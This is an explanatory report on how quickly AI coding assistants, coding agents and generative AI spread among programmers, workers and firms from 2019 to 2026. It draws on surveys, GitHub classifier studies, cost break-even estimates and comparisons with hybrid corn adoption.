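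Companies can count the code that AI writes for their own staff, even when it carries no AI signature. But each company chooses its own definition of AI-written code, and several that publish figures also sell the tools. In an early example, *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that an in-house assistant at Meta wrote 8% of the company's code and that programmers accepted 22% of its suggestions.

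### AI-written Python from 2019 to 2024

The most detailed measurement of how assistants spread relies on the style of the code instead of a signature. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to distinguish Python functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) written by people from those written by AI. For the human examples, they used functions from 2018, before capable models existed, plus some from 2022 and 2024 because programming styles change. For matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description.

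They then tested the classifier on functions it had not seen. Given one human and one AI function at random, it rated the AI one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time. They applied it to 5 million functions from 31 million commits, made by 160,097 programmers from 2019 through 2024. Of these programmers, 100,097 were in the United States, and the rest were sampled from China, France, Germany, India and Russia, with 2,000 a year from each country. The first version of the study, released in 2025, used 80 million commits by 200,000 programmers and had similar results.

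By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23% to 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. The shares for Russia and China were about 15% and 12% in the first version of the paper. American AI companies block access from both countries, so limited access explains part of the gap. Many Chinese programmers use a rival to GitHub, which makes the Chinese figure less certain.

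The American share was zero in 2020. It rose sharply after the Copilot preview in June 2021, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the releases of GPT-4 and its rivals in 2023. Programmers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their functions, compared with 27% for the most experienced. Men and women used it equally.

The 96% result probably overstates how well anyone can recognise AI code in real projects, where people edit what a model writes. Daniotti and colleagues found somewhat lower accuracy on code from real conversations with chatbots. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from commits made in 2025 and 2026 and tried to identify which ones agents had made. In comparisons of an agent's commit with a person's, their detector picked out the agent's 72% of the time using only the code changes. Even when it also used the commit messages, two-thirds of the commits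 it flagged were labelled as human. Their task was harder, partly because some of the "human" commits probably contained unsigned AI code.

An estimate for a whole country can be accurate even when many individual judgements are wrong. A constant rate of false alarms would have shown up in 2020 too, so it cannot explain a rise from zero to 29%. The estimate would be too high if people had started to write more like AI models, and the human examples from 2022 and 2024 help check for this. The main limitation is that the figures cover only public Python projects, though Daniotti and colleagues note that Microsoft and Amazon have claimed similar shares for their own code.

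### What programmers reported from 2023 to 2026

In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of respondents who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. If everyone eventually uses the tools, these figures fit a logistic curve with a speed of about 0.8. Hybrid corn spread at speeds of 0.5 to 1.0 in the districts that Griliches studied, so AI tools gained users about as fast as hybrid corn gained acreage. However, this comparison makes AI adoption look faster relative to corn than it was, because it compares a share of people with a share of land.

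A single survey can produce several adoption rates. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 79% of respondents used AI tools, while the often-quoted figure of 84% also includes those who only planned to. Among professional developers, 51% used them daily. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) reports the 84% and 51% figures.

The 2026 survey had 30,903 responses but is hard to compare with earlier ones. Our World in Data, a research website, explains that Stack Overflow used to ask about AI tools in the "development process" and now asks about AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work. The survey's respondents are also not a random sample of programmers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. The 51%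 reported for 2025 was a share of all professionals, including those who didn't use AI tools. Dividing it by the 79% who did gives a rough 2025 equivalent of 65%, so daily use among users probably rose, but by much less than comparing 51% with 73% would suggest.

Smaller surveys also show that use was common by 2025. Giray and colleagues surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November and found that 80% used generative AI regularly. For *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 109, most of them in Germany, between April and August. Of those surveyed, 90% used ChatGPT and 55% Copilot, but only 16% used Cursor, a code editor built around AI.

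Among the German respondents, 70% used AI at least a few times a week to complete code or write short pieces of it, but only 36% used it that often to fix bugs and 25% to test code. Interviewees from large companies said data rules barred them from public models, so they had to use in-house tools. Felder and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and industry contacts, which probably attracted people interested in AI. Even so, the differences between tasks show how most programmers could use AI every week while it wrote only about a quarter of the code in Daniotti and colleagues' German sample.

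The consulting firm Capgemini estimated that 46% of software professionals used generative AI in 2024 and forecast 85% for 2026, according to Giray and colleagues. Stack Overflow's share was 62% in 2024 and about 80% in 2025, similar to the share in the survey by Giray and colleagues. Reaching 85% in 2026 would take only five or six more percentage points, after a rise of 17 the year before, so the forecast seems about right, and possibly slightly low. But Capgemini's 2024 figure was much lower than Stack Overflow's, so the two were not measuring quite the same thing.

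### How much price mattered

In 2023, an assistant based on a frontier model was already cheap compared with a programmer's wage. An assistant that made 200 suggestions a day, reading 2,000 tokens of code and writing 100 for each, would have cost $13.20 a day at GPT-4's launch prices. That is about 3% of the pay of someone who earns $60 an hour. By August 2024, the same work would have cost $1.20 with GPT-4o. The saving matters more to someone who earns $10 an hour, for whom $13.20 is about a sixth of a day's pay.

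People's reasons for not using AI also suggest that price was a minor obstacle. In Giray and colleagues' survey, the 20% who did not use generative AI mainly said that they lacked the skill or time, saw no need for it, or found the tools immature. Many organisations paid for access, but fewer offered training or set clear rules.

In field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, programmers received an AI assistant for free, so price was not a barrier to using it. Cui and colleagues, who ran the experiments, found that the assistant raised the number of commits by about 13.6%, according to the first version of Daniotti and colleagues' paper. Daniotti and colleagues note that such experiments typically treat everyone with access as a user and do not measure how much each person uses the tool.

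Price was a bigger obstacle for agents than for assistants. Robbes and colleagues explain that an agent calls the model repeatedly, with inputs that often grow to tens of thousands of tokens. If an agent calls a model 50 times during an hour-long task, reading 20,000 tokens each time and writing 20,000 in total, one attempt costs $31.20 at GPT-4's launch prices. If a person would charge $60 for the task and checking the result costs $15, the agent has to succeed 77% of the time to be worth using. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices in June 2024, the attempt costs $3.30 and the required success rate falls to 31%. Cheaper tokens therefore mattered little for assistants but may have made agents worth using for some tasks.

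### Whether the tools helped the people who used them

People may use a tool heavily even if it slows them down. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI, mainly through Cursor, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Robbes and colleagues add that the developers accepted only 44% of the code that AI generated and spent 9% of their time waiting for it. The developers used tools from early 2025 and worked alongside them instead of handing over whole tasks.

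The break-even formula helps explain this result. An expert working on familiar code can often make a change quickly, so explaining the job to a model and checking its work take up a large share of the time saved. Checking takes time even with simple assistants. In another study that Robbes and colleagues cite, programmers using Copilot spent 22% of their time evaluating its suggestions and 14% writing new code.

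Daniotti and colleagues compared each American programmer's output in different quarters and estimated that going from no AI to 29% AI-written functions raised the number of commits by 3.6% overall. The gain was 6.2% for senior programmers and not statistically significant for those early in their careers. AI use was also associated with more new combinations of software libraries (ready-made packages of code), which suggests that programmers were trying unfamiliar kinds of work.

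These estimated gains may be too low, because errors in the classifier blur the difference between heavy and light users. They could also be too high, since a programmer who starts a new project may commit more code and use more AI without one causing the other. Commits are an imperfect measure of output, because more commits do not necessarily mean better software. METR instead measured how long it took to finish a task. Both results can be right if AI slows experts down on code they know well but helps them with unfamiliar work.

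The newest programmers used AI most and gained least from it, whereas hybrid corn spread fastest where it was most profitable. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior programmers may be better at noticing a model's mistakes. Beginners may also have fewer habits to change. Whatever the reasons, a high adoption rate is weak evidence that a model had crossed the threshold for the work people used it on.

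### Coding agents since 2025

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 14% of respondents used AI agents at work every day. By April 2026 the share was 37%, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which reports on a shorter survey. Senior executives (50%) and software architects (52%) were more likely to use agents daily than developers were (40%).

The share of GitHub projects with traces of coding agents rose similarly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), an earlier paper by Robbes and colleagues, reports a share of 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. In February 2026, they found traces in 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects. By early April, the range was 26% to 33%. The higher figures allow for projects that used agents without leaving a signature.

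Robbes and colleagues also dated the first trace in each project. Adoption took off at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and sped up again in mid-May, around the time OpenAI released Codex and Google released Jules. It slowed between September and December, then picked up sharply at the start of 2026. They link this rise to better models released in late 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5.

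If everyone eventually uses agents, the survey figures imply a logistic speed of about 1.5 a year, as do the low estimates for GitHub. At that speed, use rises from 12% to 88% in 2.7 years, faster than hybrid corn spread even in the districts that adopted it fastest. But the GitHub count can only rise, because it includes every project where an agent has ever been used, and the two Stack Overflow surveys may have reached different people.

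New projects use agents far more than old ones. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, applied the same method to 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found traces of agents in at least 72%. Among projects with clear signs of adoption, 41% of the new ones and 21% of the old ones had used agents to help with more than a fifth of their commits. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, so their developers are unusually keen users. Starting afresh also makes agents easier to adopt, as it did with electric motors. A new project has no old code for an agent to misunderstand and no established team whose habits have to change.

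Agents still write a small share of the code in older projects. Horikawa and colleagues studied 1,226 active projects that began before April 2020 and had each received at least one pull request from an agent. Claude Code signed commits in 906 of them (74%) between June 2025 and August 2026, but all the agents the researchers could identify signed only about 6% of commits. The true share is higher, because many users remove signatures and the researchers could not identify Codex, but counting only projects would greatly overestimate how much of the work agents did.

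Adoption also varies widely between companies. In February 2026, Robbes and colleagues found configuration files for agents in 26% of Microsoft's public projects, 15% of Meta's, 13% of Amazon's, 10% of Google's and 2% of those at HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing computer systems. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, which gives it a reason to use agents early and visibly. These figures are weak evidence of how much the companies use agents in their private code.

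Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the code its staff contributed in September 2026. The company is the leading case but a very unusual one, since it develops the model, sells the agent and employs people who know both well. Its figure shows how much code agents can write when there are few obstacles to using them. Other companies may take much longer to reach that share, or may not want to.

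As the break-even formula predicts, most programmers limit agents to work they can check. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, the main uses of AI were generating code in familiar areas (67%) and debugging (61%), while only 20% of respondents used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. The survey also found that 48% trusted AI when they could easily verify the output, and only 7% trusted it with important work decisions.

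### How long the step took

The table below gives two possible threshold dates for each kind of tool. For assistants, the early date is June 2021, when the Copilot preview came out, and the late date is March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. For agents, the early date is June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became good enough for hour-long programming tasks with a quick check, and the late date is February 2025, when Claude Code made such work convenient. Where a source gives only a year for a Stack Overflow survey, the table assumes June.

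| Tool | Threshold date | Adoption measure | Date reached | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | June 2021 or March 2023 | Half of Stack Overflow respondents use AI tools | About October 2023 | 28 or 7 |
| Assistants | June 2021 or March 2023 | AI writes 29% of US Python functions on GitHub | December 2024 | 42 or 21 |
| Assistants | June 2021 or March 2023 | Half of professionals use AI tools daily | June 2025 | 48 or 27 |
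| Agents | June 2024 or February 2025 | 14% of Stack Overflow respondents use agents daily | June 2025 | 12 or 4 |
| Agents | June 2024 or February 2025 | Agents sign 6% of commits in older projects | About January 2026 | 19 or 11 |
| Agents | June 2024 or February 2025 | 37% of Stack Overflow respondents use agents daily | April 2026 | 22 or 14 |
| Agents | June 2024 or February 2025 | A quarter of established GitHub projects show traces | April 2026 | 22 or 14 |
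| Agents | June 2024 or February 2025 | Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code | September 2026 | 27 or 19 |

The date when adoption reached half of Stack Overflow's respondents is estimated by drawing a straight line between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. The 6% of commits is an average over fifteen months, so its date in the table is the middle of that period.

For assistants, the choice of threshold changes every lag by 21 months, and the choice of measure changes it by up to 20 months. Depending on both choices, the same data can give a lag of seven months or four years.

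AI assistants probably reached the threshold for useful simple suggestions before March 2023. Stack Overflow's 2023 survey found that 44% of respondents already used AI tools, and most of them probably began with Copilot or ChatGPT before GPT-4 came out. Quick suggestions are worth using if more than one in twelve is right, and Meta's programmers accepted more than one in five. But using early adoption to date the threshold is circular, and METR's trial shows that programmers can be wrong about whether a tool helps them. The earliest plausible date is June 2021, since few people had access to an assistant before then.

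The share of code that AI writes gives a fairer comparison with hybrid corn. In the fastest corn districts (a speed of 1.00), hybrids would take about 44 months to go from 1% to 29% of the acreage. AI was writing 29% of American Python functions 42 months after the preview of Copilot, so programmers adopted assistants about as fast as farmers in those districts adopted hybrid corn. Counted from the release of GPT-4, reaching 29% took half as long, but AI's share was already well above zero at that point. If the share kept growing at corn's speeds of 0.5 to 1.00, it would reach half of those functions between late 2025 and autumn 2026.

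The lag for agents depends even more on the task. If checking an hour-long job takes 45 minutes, no model was good enough until Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That was only five months before the survey in which 37% of respondents used agents daily. By that standard, the 14% who used them daily in 2025 would have started before any model was good enough. Some of them probably had work that was easier to check, and others may have overestimated how much time the agent saved.

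## How fast other professions followed and what holds use back

By May 2026, 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024. Generative AI here means any tool that produces text, images, audio or video on request, including chatbots. People in a few other professions, such as public relations and financial advice, were as likely to use it as software developers. But daily use is much rarer, and firms report less use than their workers do.

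### How many workers use AI

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming publish a quarterly estimate of the share of American workers who use generative AI. They ask employed people aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The online panel is not a random sample, but the survey closely matches official figures on hours, earnings and job tenure. Some respondents may not count AI features built into other software, so the true share could be higher.

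A third of workers had begun using generative AI within 21 months of ChatGPT's release. Assuming 1% used it at the start and everyone eventually will, adoption grew at a logistic rate of about 2.2 a year, more than twice the rate for hybrid corn in the districts that adopted it fastest. From August 2024 to May 2026, the rate was about 0.3. People with an obvious use for a chatbot and the freedom to try one probably started right away, so the remaining workers had less reason to use one or faced more obstacles.

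In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the adoption of generative AI with that of earlier technologies. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, about 40% of American adults used generative AI for some purpose, while 20% used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market model. Overall use also grew faster than internet use, but use at work grew only about as fast as it had for the PC. The comparison favours AI, because a PC was a large purchase and anyone with a browser can open a free chatbot. It also doesn't account for the hours people spend using each technology.

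The adoption rate depends on how often someone has to use AI to count as a user. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives weekly and daily figures from the same survey. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees.

| Survey | What counts as use at work | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Any use | May 2026 | 45% |
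| Bick and colleagues | At least once in the past week | November 2025 | 35% |
| Bick and colleagues | Daily in the past week | November 2025 | 12% |
| Gallup | At least a few times a year | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Gallup | At least a few times a week | Early 2026 | 28% |
| Gallup | Daily | Early 2026 | 13% |

About 51% of professional programmers used AI tools daily in mid-2025, four times the share of all workers who did so a few months later. Other surveys are less consistent. According to Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, the Pew Research Center found in October 2025 that about one in five American workers used AI on the job. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one recent survey, by Hartley and colleagues, shows a fall in use at work.

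In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) broke the figures down by occupation and task. They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from a government database, and asked which ones they did and which of those AI regularly helped with. Between August 2025 and May 2026, about 80% of public relations specialists, financial advisers and chief executives used AI at work, compared with 79% of software developers, 10% of licensed practical nurses and 8% of receptionists. Some occupations had as few as 20 respondents, which may explain the surprisingly high figure of 61% for construction equipment operators.

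Bick and colleagues call AI use at work "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the highest rate for any single task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. People who use AI at work also spend no more hours a week on it than they did in November 2024.

Scientists are among the heavier users. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week.

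### Why firms report less use than workers

In September 2023 the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Under that wording, a furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", and the share immediately rose to about 17%.

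Healthcare's AI use reached 24.6% under the broader question by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. An executive order then led the Census Bureau to change the wording again and ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

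The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of the gap between worker and firm adoption rates to the original survey question, which asked firms only about using AI in production. European firms are on average five times as likely to use AI for some purpose as to use it in production. That ratio implies that about 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025, when 7% used it in production. But when American firms were asked the broader question several months later, only half that share reported using AI. The wording therefore explains a good part of the gap but not all of it.

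Large firms use AI more than small ones, at about 41% in October 2026 compared with 21% to 24% in the size groups below 50 employees. According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, while firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% and employ only 27%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

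In November 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, but firms that said they used AI employed only 32% of workers. Unless one of the surveys is well off, some people must use AI at firms that say they don't. Bonney and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they asked separately about employees' tasks. Employees used AI in 23% of firms, which accounted for 41% of employment, and sometimes the firm itself had not adopted it.

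An employee can become a user in a day by rewriting an email with a free chatbot, but a firm that wants to use AI in its operations may have to choose a supplier, review security and train people. The person who fills in the Census form may also not know whether colleagues use AI, and about a tenth of respondents say they don't know whether the business does.

Senior executives report much more use. In a November 2025 survey described by Allen, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of workers, and firms that used language models employed 54%. Executives may feel pressure to say their companies use AI, and Allen treats the survey as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools. Only about 10% of businesses responded during the winter Census survey, which weakens the Census figures too.

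### What models could do and what people use them for

In 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure that compares what language models could do in each occupation with what people use Claude to do. The estimates of what models could do come from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who scored thousands of work tasks. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to achieve that, and 0 otherwise.

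For the observed part, Anthropic matches records of Claude's use to the same list of tasks. A feasible task counts as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use. It gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if a person works on it with Claude. In simplified form:

observed exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × weight)

Suppose someone spends 50% of the working week drafting letters, 30% analysing figures and 20% meeting clients. A language model alone could double the speed of the drafting and analysis, so theoretical exposure is 80%. Observed exposure counts automated work in full and assisted work at half. If Claude drafts the letters automatically and people analyse the figures with its help, observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 65%.

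In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no observed exposure.

The gap between 94% and 33% overstates how much feasible work people do without AI. Work shared with Claude gets half weight, so an occupation whose workers used its help on every task would score only about 50%. The records also cover only one company's users, so a task that people do only with ChatGPT counts as uncovered. However, the theoretical scores date from early 2023, and today's models can do more.

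Matching conversations to tasks introduces further errors. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph may be writing a legal brief or a research report, but the conversation rarely shows which. Bick and colleagues found that over 15% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's published data are classified as editing written material, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. They also found that the mix of tasks in records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had a correlation of at most 0.38 between any two companies. The records should agree much more closely if all three measured AI use in the economy well.

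Surveys of workers have a different limitation, since they can miss AI that companies use without their workers. Only 27% of data entry keyers say they use AI, although Anthropic puts the occupation's exposure at 67%. Customer service representatives rank second in exposure, yet only 30% say they use it. Misclassified conversations may explain some of this difference. But if a company connects Claude directly to its systems to answer customers, its human representatives may never use AI themselves, so they wouldn't report it.

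Anthropic (2026) also asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely by itself. Their answers were systematically higher than the observed exposure of their occupations and lower than the theoretical exposure. These users probably find AI more useful than most people do, because about 30% of them had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and the survey left out people who rarely used Claude.

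### Testing the explanations for slow uptake

Price explains little of the delay for chatbots. At the average 13-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI estimates, the cost of a fixed level of AI performance dropped about 90-fold between August 2024 and May 2026. Over the same period, the share of American workers using AI rose by 12 percentage points. Businesses that do without AI seldom blame the cost either. The North Carolina Department of Commerce analysed the state's Census responses from the winter of 2025–26 and listed the reasons of businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months:

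| Reason | Share of these businesses |
|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% |
| Privacy or security | 22% |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% |
| Too expensive | 7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% |

These answers need careful interpretation. An owner who sees no use for AI never considers what it costs. "Not applicable" may be a sound judgement for a roofing firm, but it may also come from someone who hasn't seen what current models can do.

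The need for reliable answers holds back AI use for some tasks. Bick and colleagues used the theoretical exposure scores to predict how many workers would use AI for each task, then compared the predictions with actual use.

| Task | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe medical treatments or devices | 26% | 5% |
| Evaluate patients' or clients' conditions | 18% | 4% |
| Check documents for accuracy or compliance | 28% | 8% |
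| Research laws and precedents | 28% | 50% |
| Develop business or marketing plans | 28% | 52% |

The break-even calculation helps explain the difference. To check a model's judgement of a patient, a clinician may have to repeat most of the examination, whereas a lawyer can look up a case the model has cited. The use of AI in legal research also shows that AI can be worth using even where errors are serious, if people can check its work quickly.

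However, some people use AI for much of their work while others with similar jobs hardly use it, and unreliable models cannot explain why two people make different choices about the same task. The task accounts for only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises that to 44%, but age, sex, race and education contribute almost nothing.

Learning is a likely reason, because someone who has worked out how to instruct a model for one task can use that knowledge on the next. Among people who use AI for at least one task, those who were already using it six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. Enthusiasts may simply start earlier, so Bick and colleagues also looked at how often other people use AI for the rest of a worker's tasks. Suppose two people both write letters, but one also analyses data, for which AI is popular, and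 the other orders supplies, for which it is not. If learning carries over, the first should also be more likely to use AI for letters.

The results fit this prediction. A 10-point increase in AI use on a worker's other tasks was associated with a 5- to 7-point increase on the task in question. The estimate assumes that people keen on AI do not end up in jobs with more AI-friendly tasks, which is doubtful. The lower figure partly addresses this by comparing people within the same broad group of occupations.

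Employers can speed up this learning or prevent it. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots should be useful. Workers thought ChatGPT could make them much more productive, but employers' restrictions and a perceived need for training often kept them from using it. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work.

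Later Danish data show how much employers matter. A typical worker's chatbot use is 83% when the employer encourages it and 47% otherwise, and the gap between men and women is 5 percentage points rather than 12. Employers probably encourage AI most where it is most useful, so encouragement doesn't explain all of the difference. It still has the largest effect of any of these explanations, and it involves no change in the model.

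The evidence that the need for company data and extra software holds back AI use is more mixed. The need for extra software doesn't seem to have kept people from starting. If it had, use would be highest in occupations where a language model alone is enough. But scores that count only tasks a language model can do alone explain 5% of the differences in use between occupations, compared with 50% for scores that also count tasks needing extra software. The lack of a connection to company records may still limit what people do with AI once they start. For example, 11% of the people who estimate project costs use AI to do it, compared with a predicted 28%, and Bick and colleagues suggest that access to an organisation's data may be one obstacle.

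Rules and liability seem to restrict particular tasks more than whole industries. Finance is heavily regulated, yet 34% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in early May 2026, compared with 20% of all businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Kent Applied reports that health care and social assistance was also slightly above average in October. A doctor's office can use AI to write letters or advertise its services without using it for prescriptions. Confidentiality is probably a greater obstacle for clerical staff. The exposure scores predict that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17% do.

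Most firms have not reorganised their work around AI. In North Carolina, 63% of businesses that used it had made no operational changes to support it, and only 16% had introduced new workflows. Nationally, 57% of AI-using firms used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Employees can use a chatbot without any reorganisation, so the lack of it explains AI's small effects better than it explains slow uptake. In science, for example, AI helps researchers produce ideas faster, but laboratories still have to test them. About 41% of the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk.

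### How fast the rest of working life will follow

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists who also worked on the Princeton reliability tests, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their view, a better model changes little until companies build products with it, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt. They think people and institutions limit the speed of these steps, however fast the models improve. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

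They also doubt that AI has spread unusually fast so far. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Later evidence on its effects supports their view. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that most Danish employers in the affected occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives, but the researchers ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, and the executives expected AI to raise productivity by just 1.4% over the next three.

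Others expect much shorter lags. Anthropic (2025) called the speed of AI adoption unprecedented. People who take this view point out that a firm needs little new equipment to use AI, unlike a factory that had to replace its steam plant. An AI agent can also help install itself by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records. Eventually a firm might buy a finished AI worker instead of a tool that its staff must be trained to use.

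In programming, the share of Stack Overflow's survey respondents who use agents daily rose from 14% to 37% in about ten months. People also hand over more work when a product allows it. Anthropic found that a typical blog post or article took 13 rounds of conversation in its chat products but a single instruction in Claude Code. Claude Code users may simply be more willing to delegate, but the comparison shows that some already expect finished work from AI.

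Narayanan and Kapoor could answer this evidence by pointing out that programmers face few of the obstacles common in medicine or law, because they can run automatic tests, need no licence and can build their own tools. A hospital that bought a finished AI worker would still have to give it access to records, supervise it and answer for its mistakes.

The other side can reply that firms hire human contractors within weeks despite similar problems. If an AI system could do a contractor's whole job, firms could start using it almost as quickly, so slow adoption may just mean that models are not yet good enough. In the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's work was acceptable on only 15.8% of freelance projects, which supports this view. If it is right, the lag could shrink suddenly once models improve, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would expect better models to make much less difference.

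The data from 2026 give a partial test of whether institutions or the models' abilities set the pace of adoption. If institutions do, use should rise fairly steadily regardless of which models come out. If abilities do, use should speed up after large improvements, as the use of coding agents did at the start of 2026. Among American workers, use has risen by 2 to 3 percentage points a quarter since early 2025, and the latest rise was the smallest. Among firms, the share using AI in the Census survey rose by 6.5 points a year from November 2025 to April 2026, then by 9.6 points a year until October. Single surveys often differ by up to a point, so that acceleration is uncertain, and it is far smaller than the one among programmers.

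Businesses have also been about right in their forecasts. In the winter of 2025–26, they expected 22% of firms to be using AI within six months, and 21% to 22% were using it in July. So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the spread of AI outside software better. But these figures mostly describe tools that people use themselves, and few companies can yet buy an AI system that does a whole job. If such systems spread, surveys of workers might miss them because they cover only workers' own use of AI.
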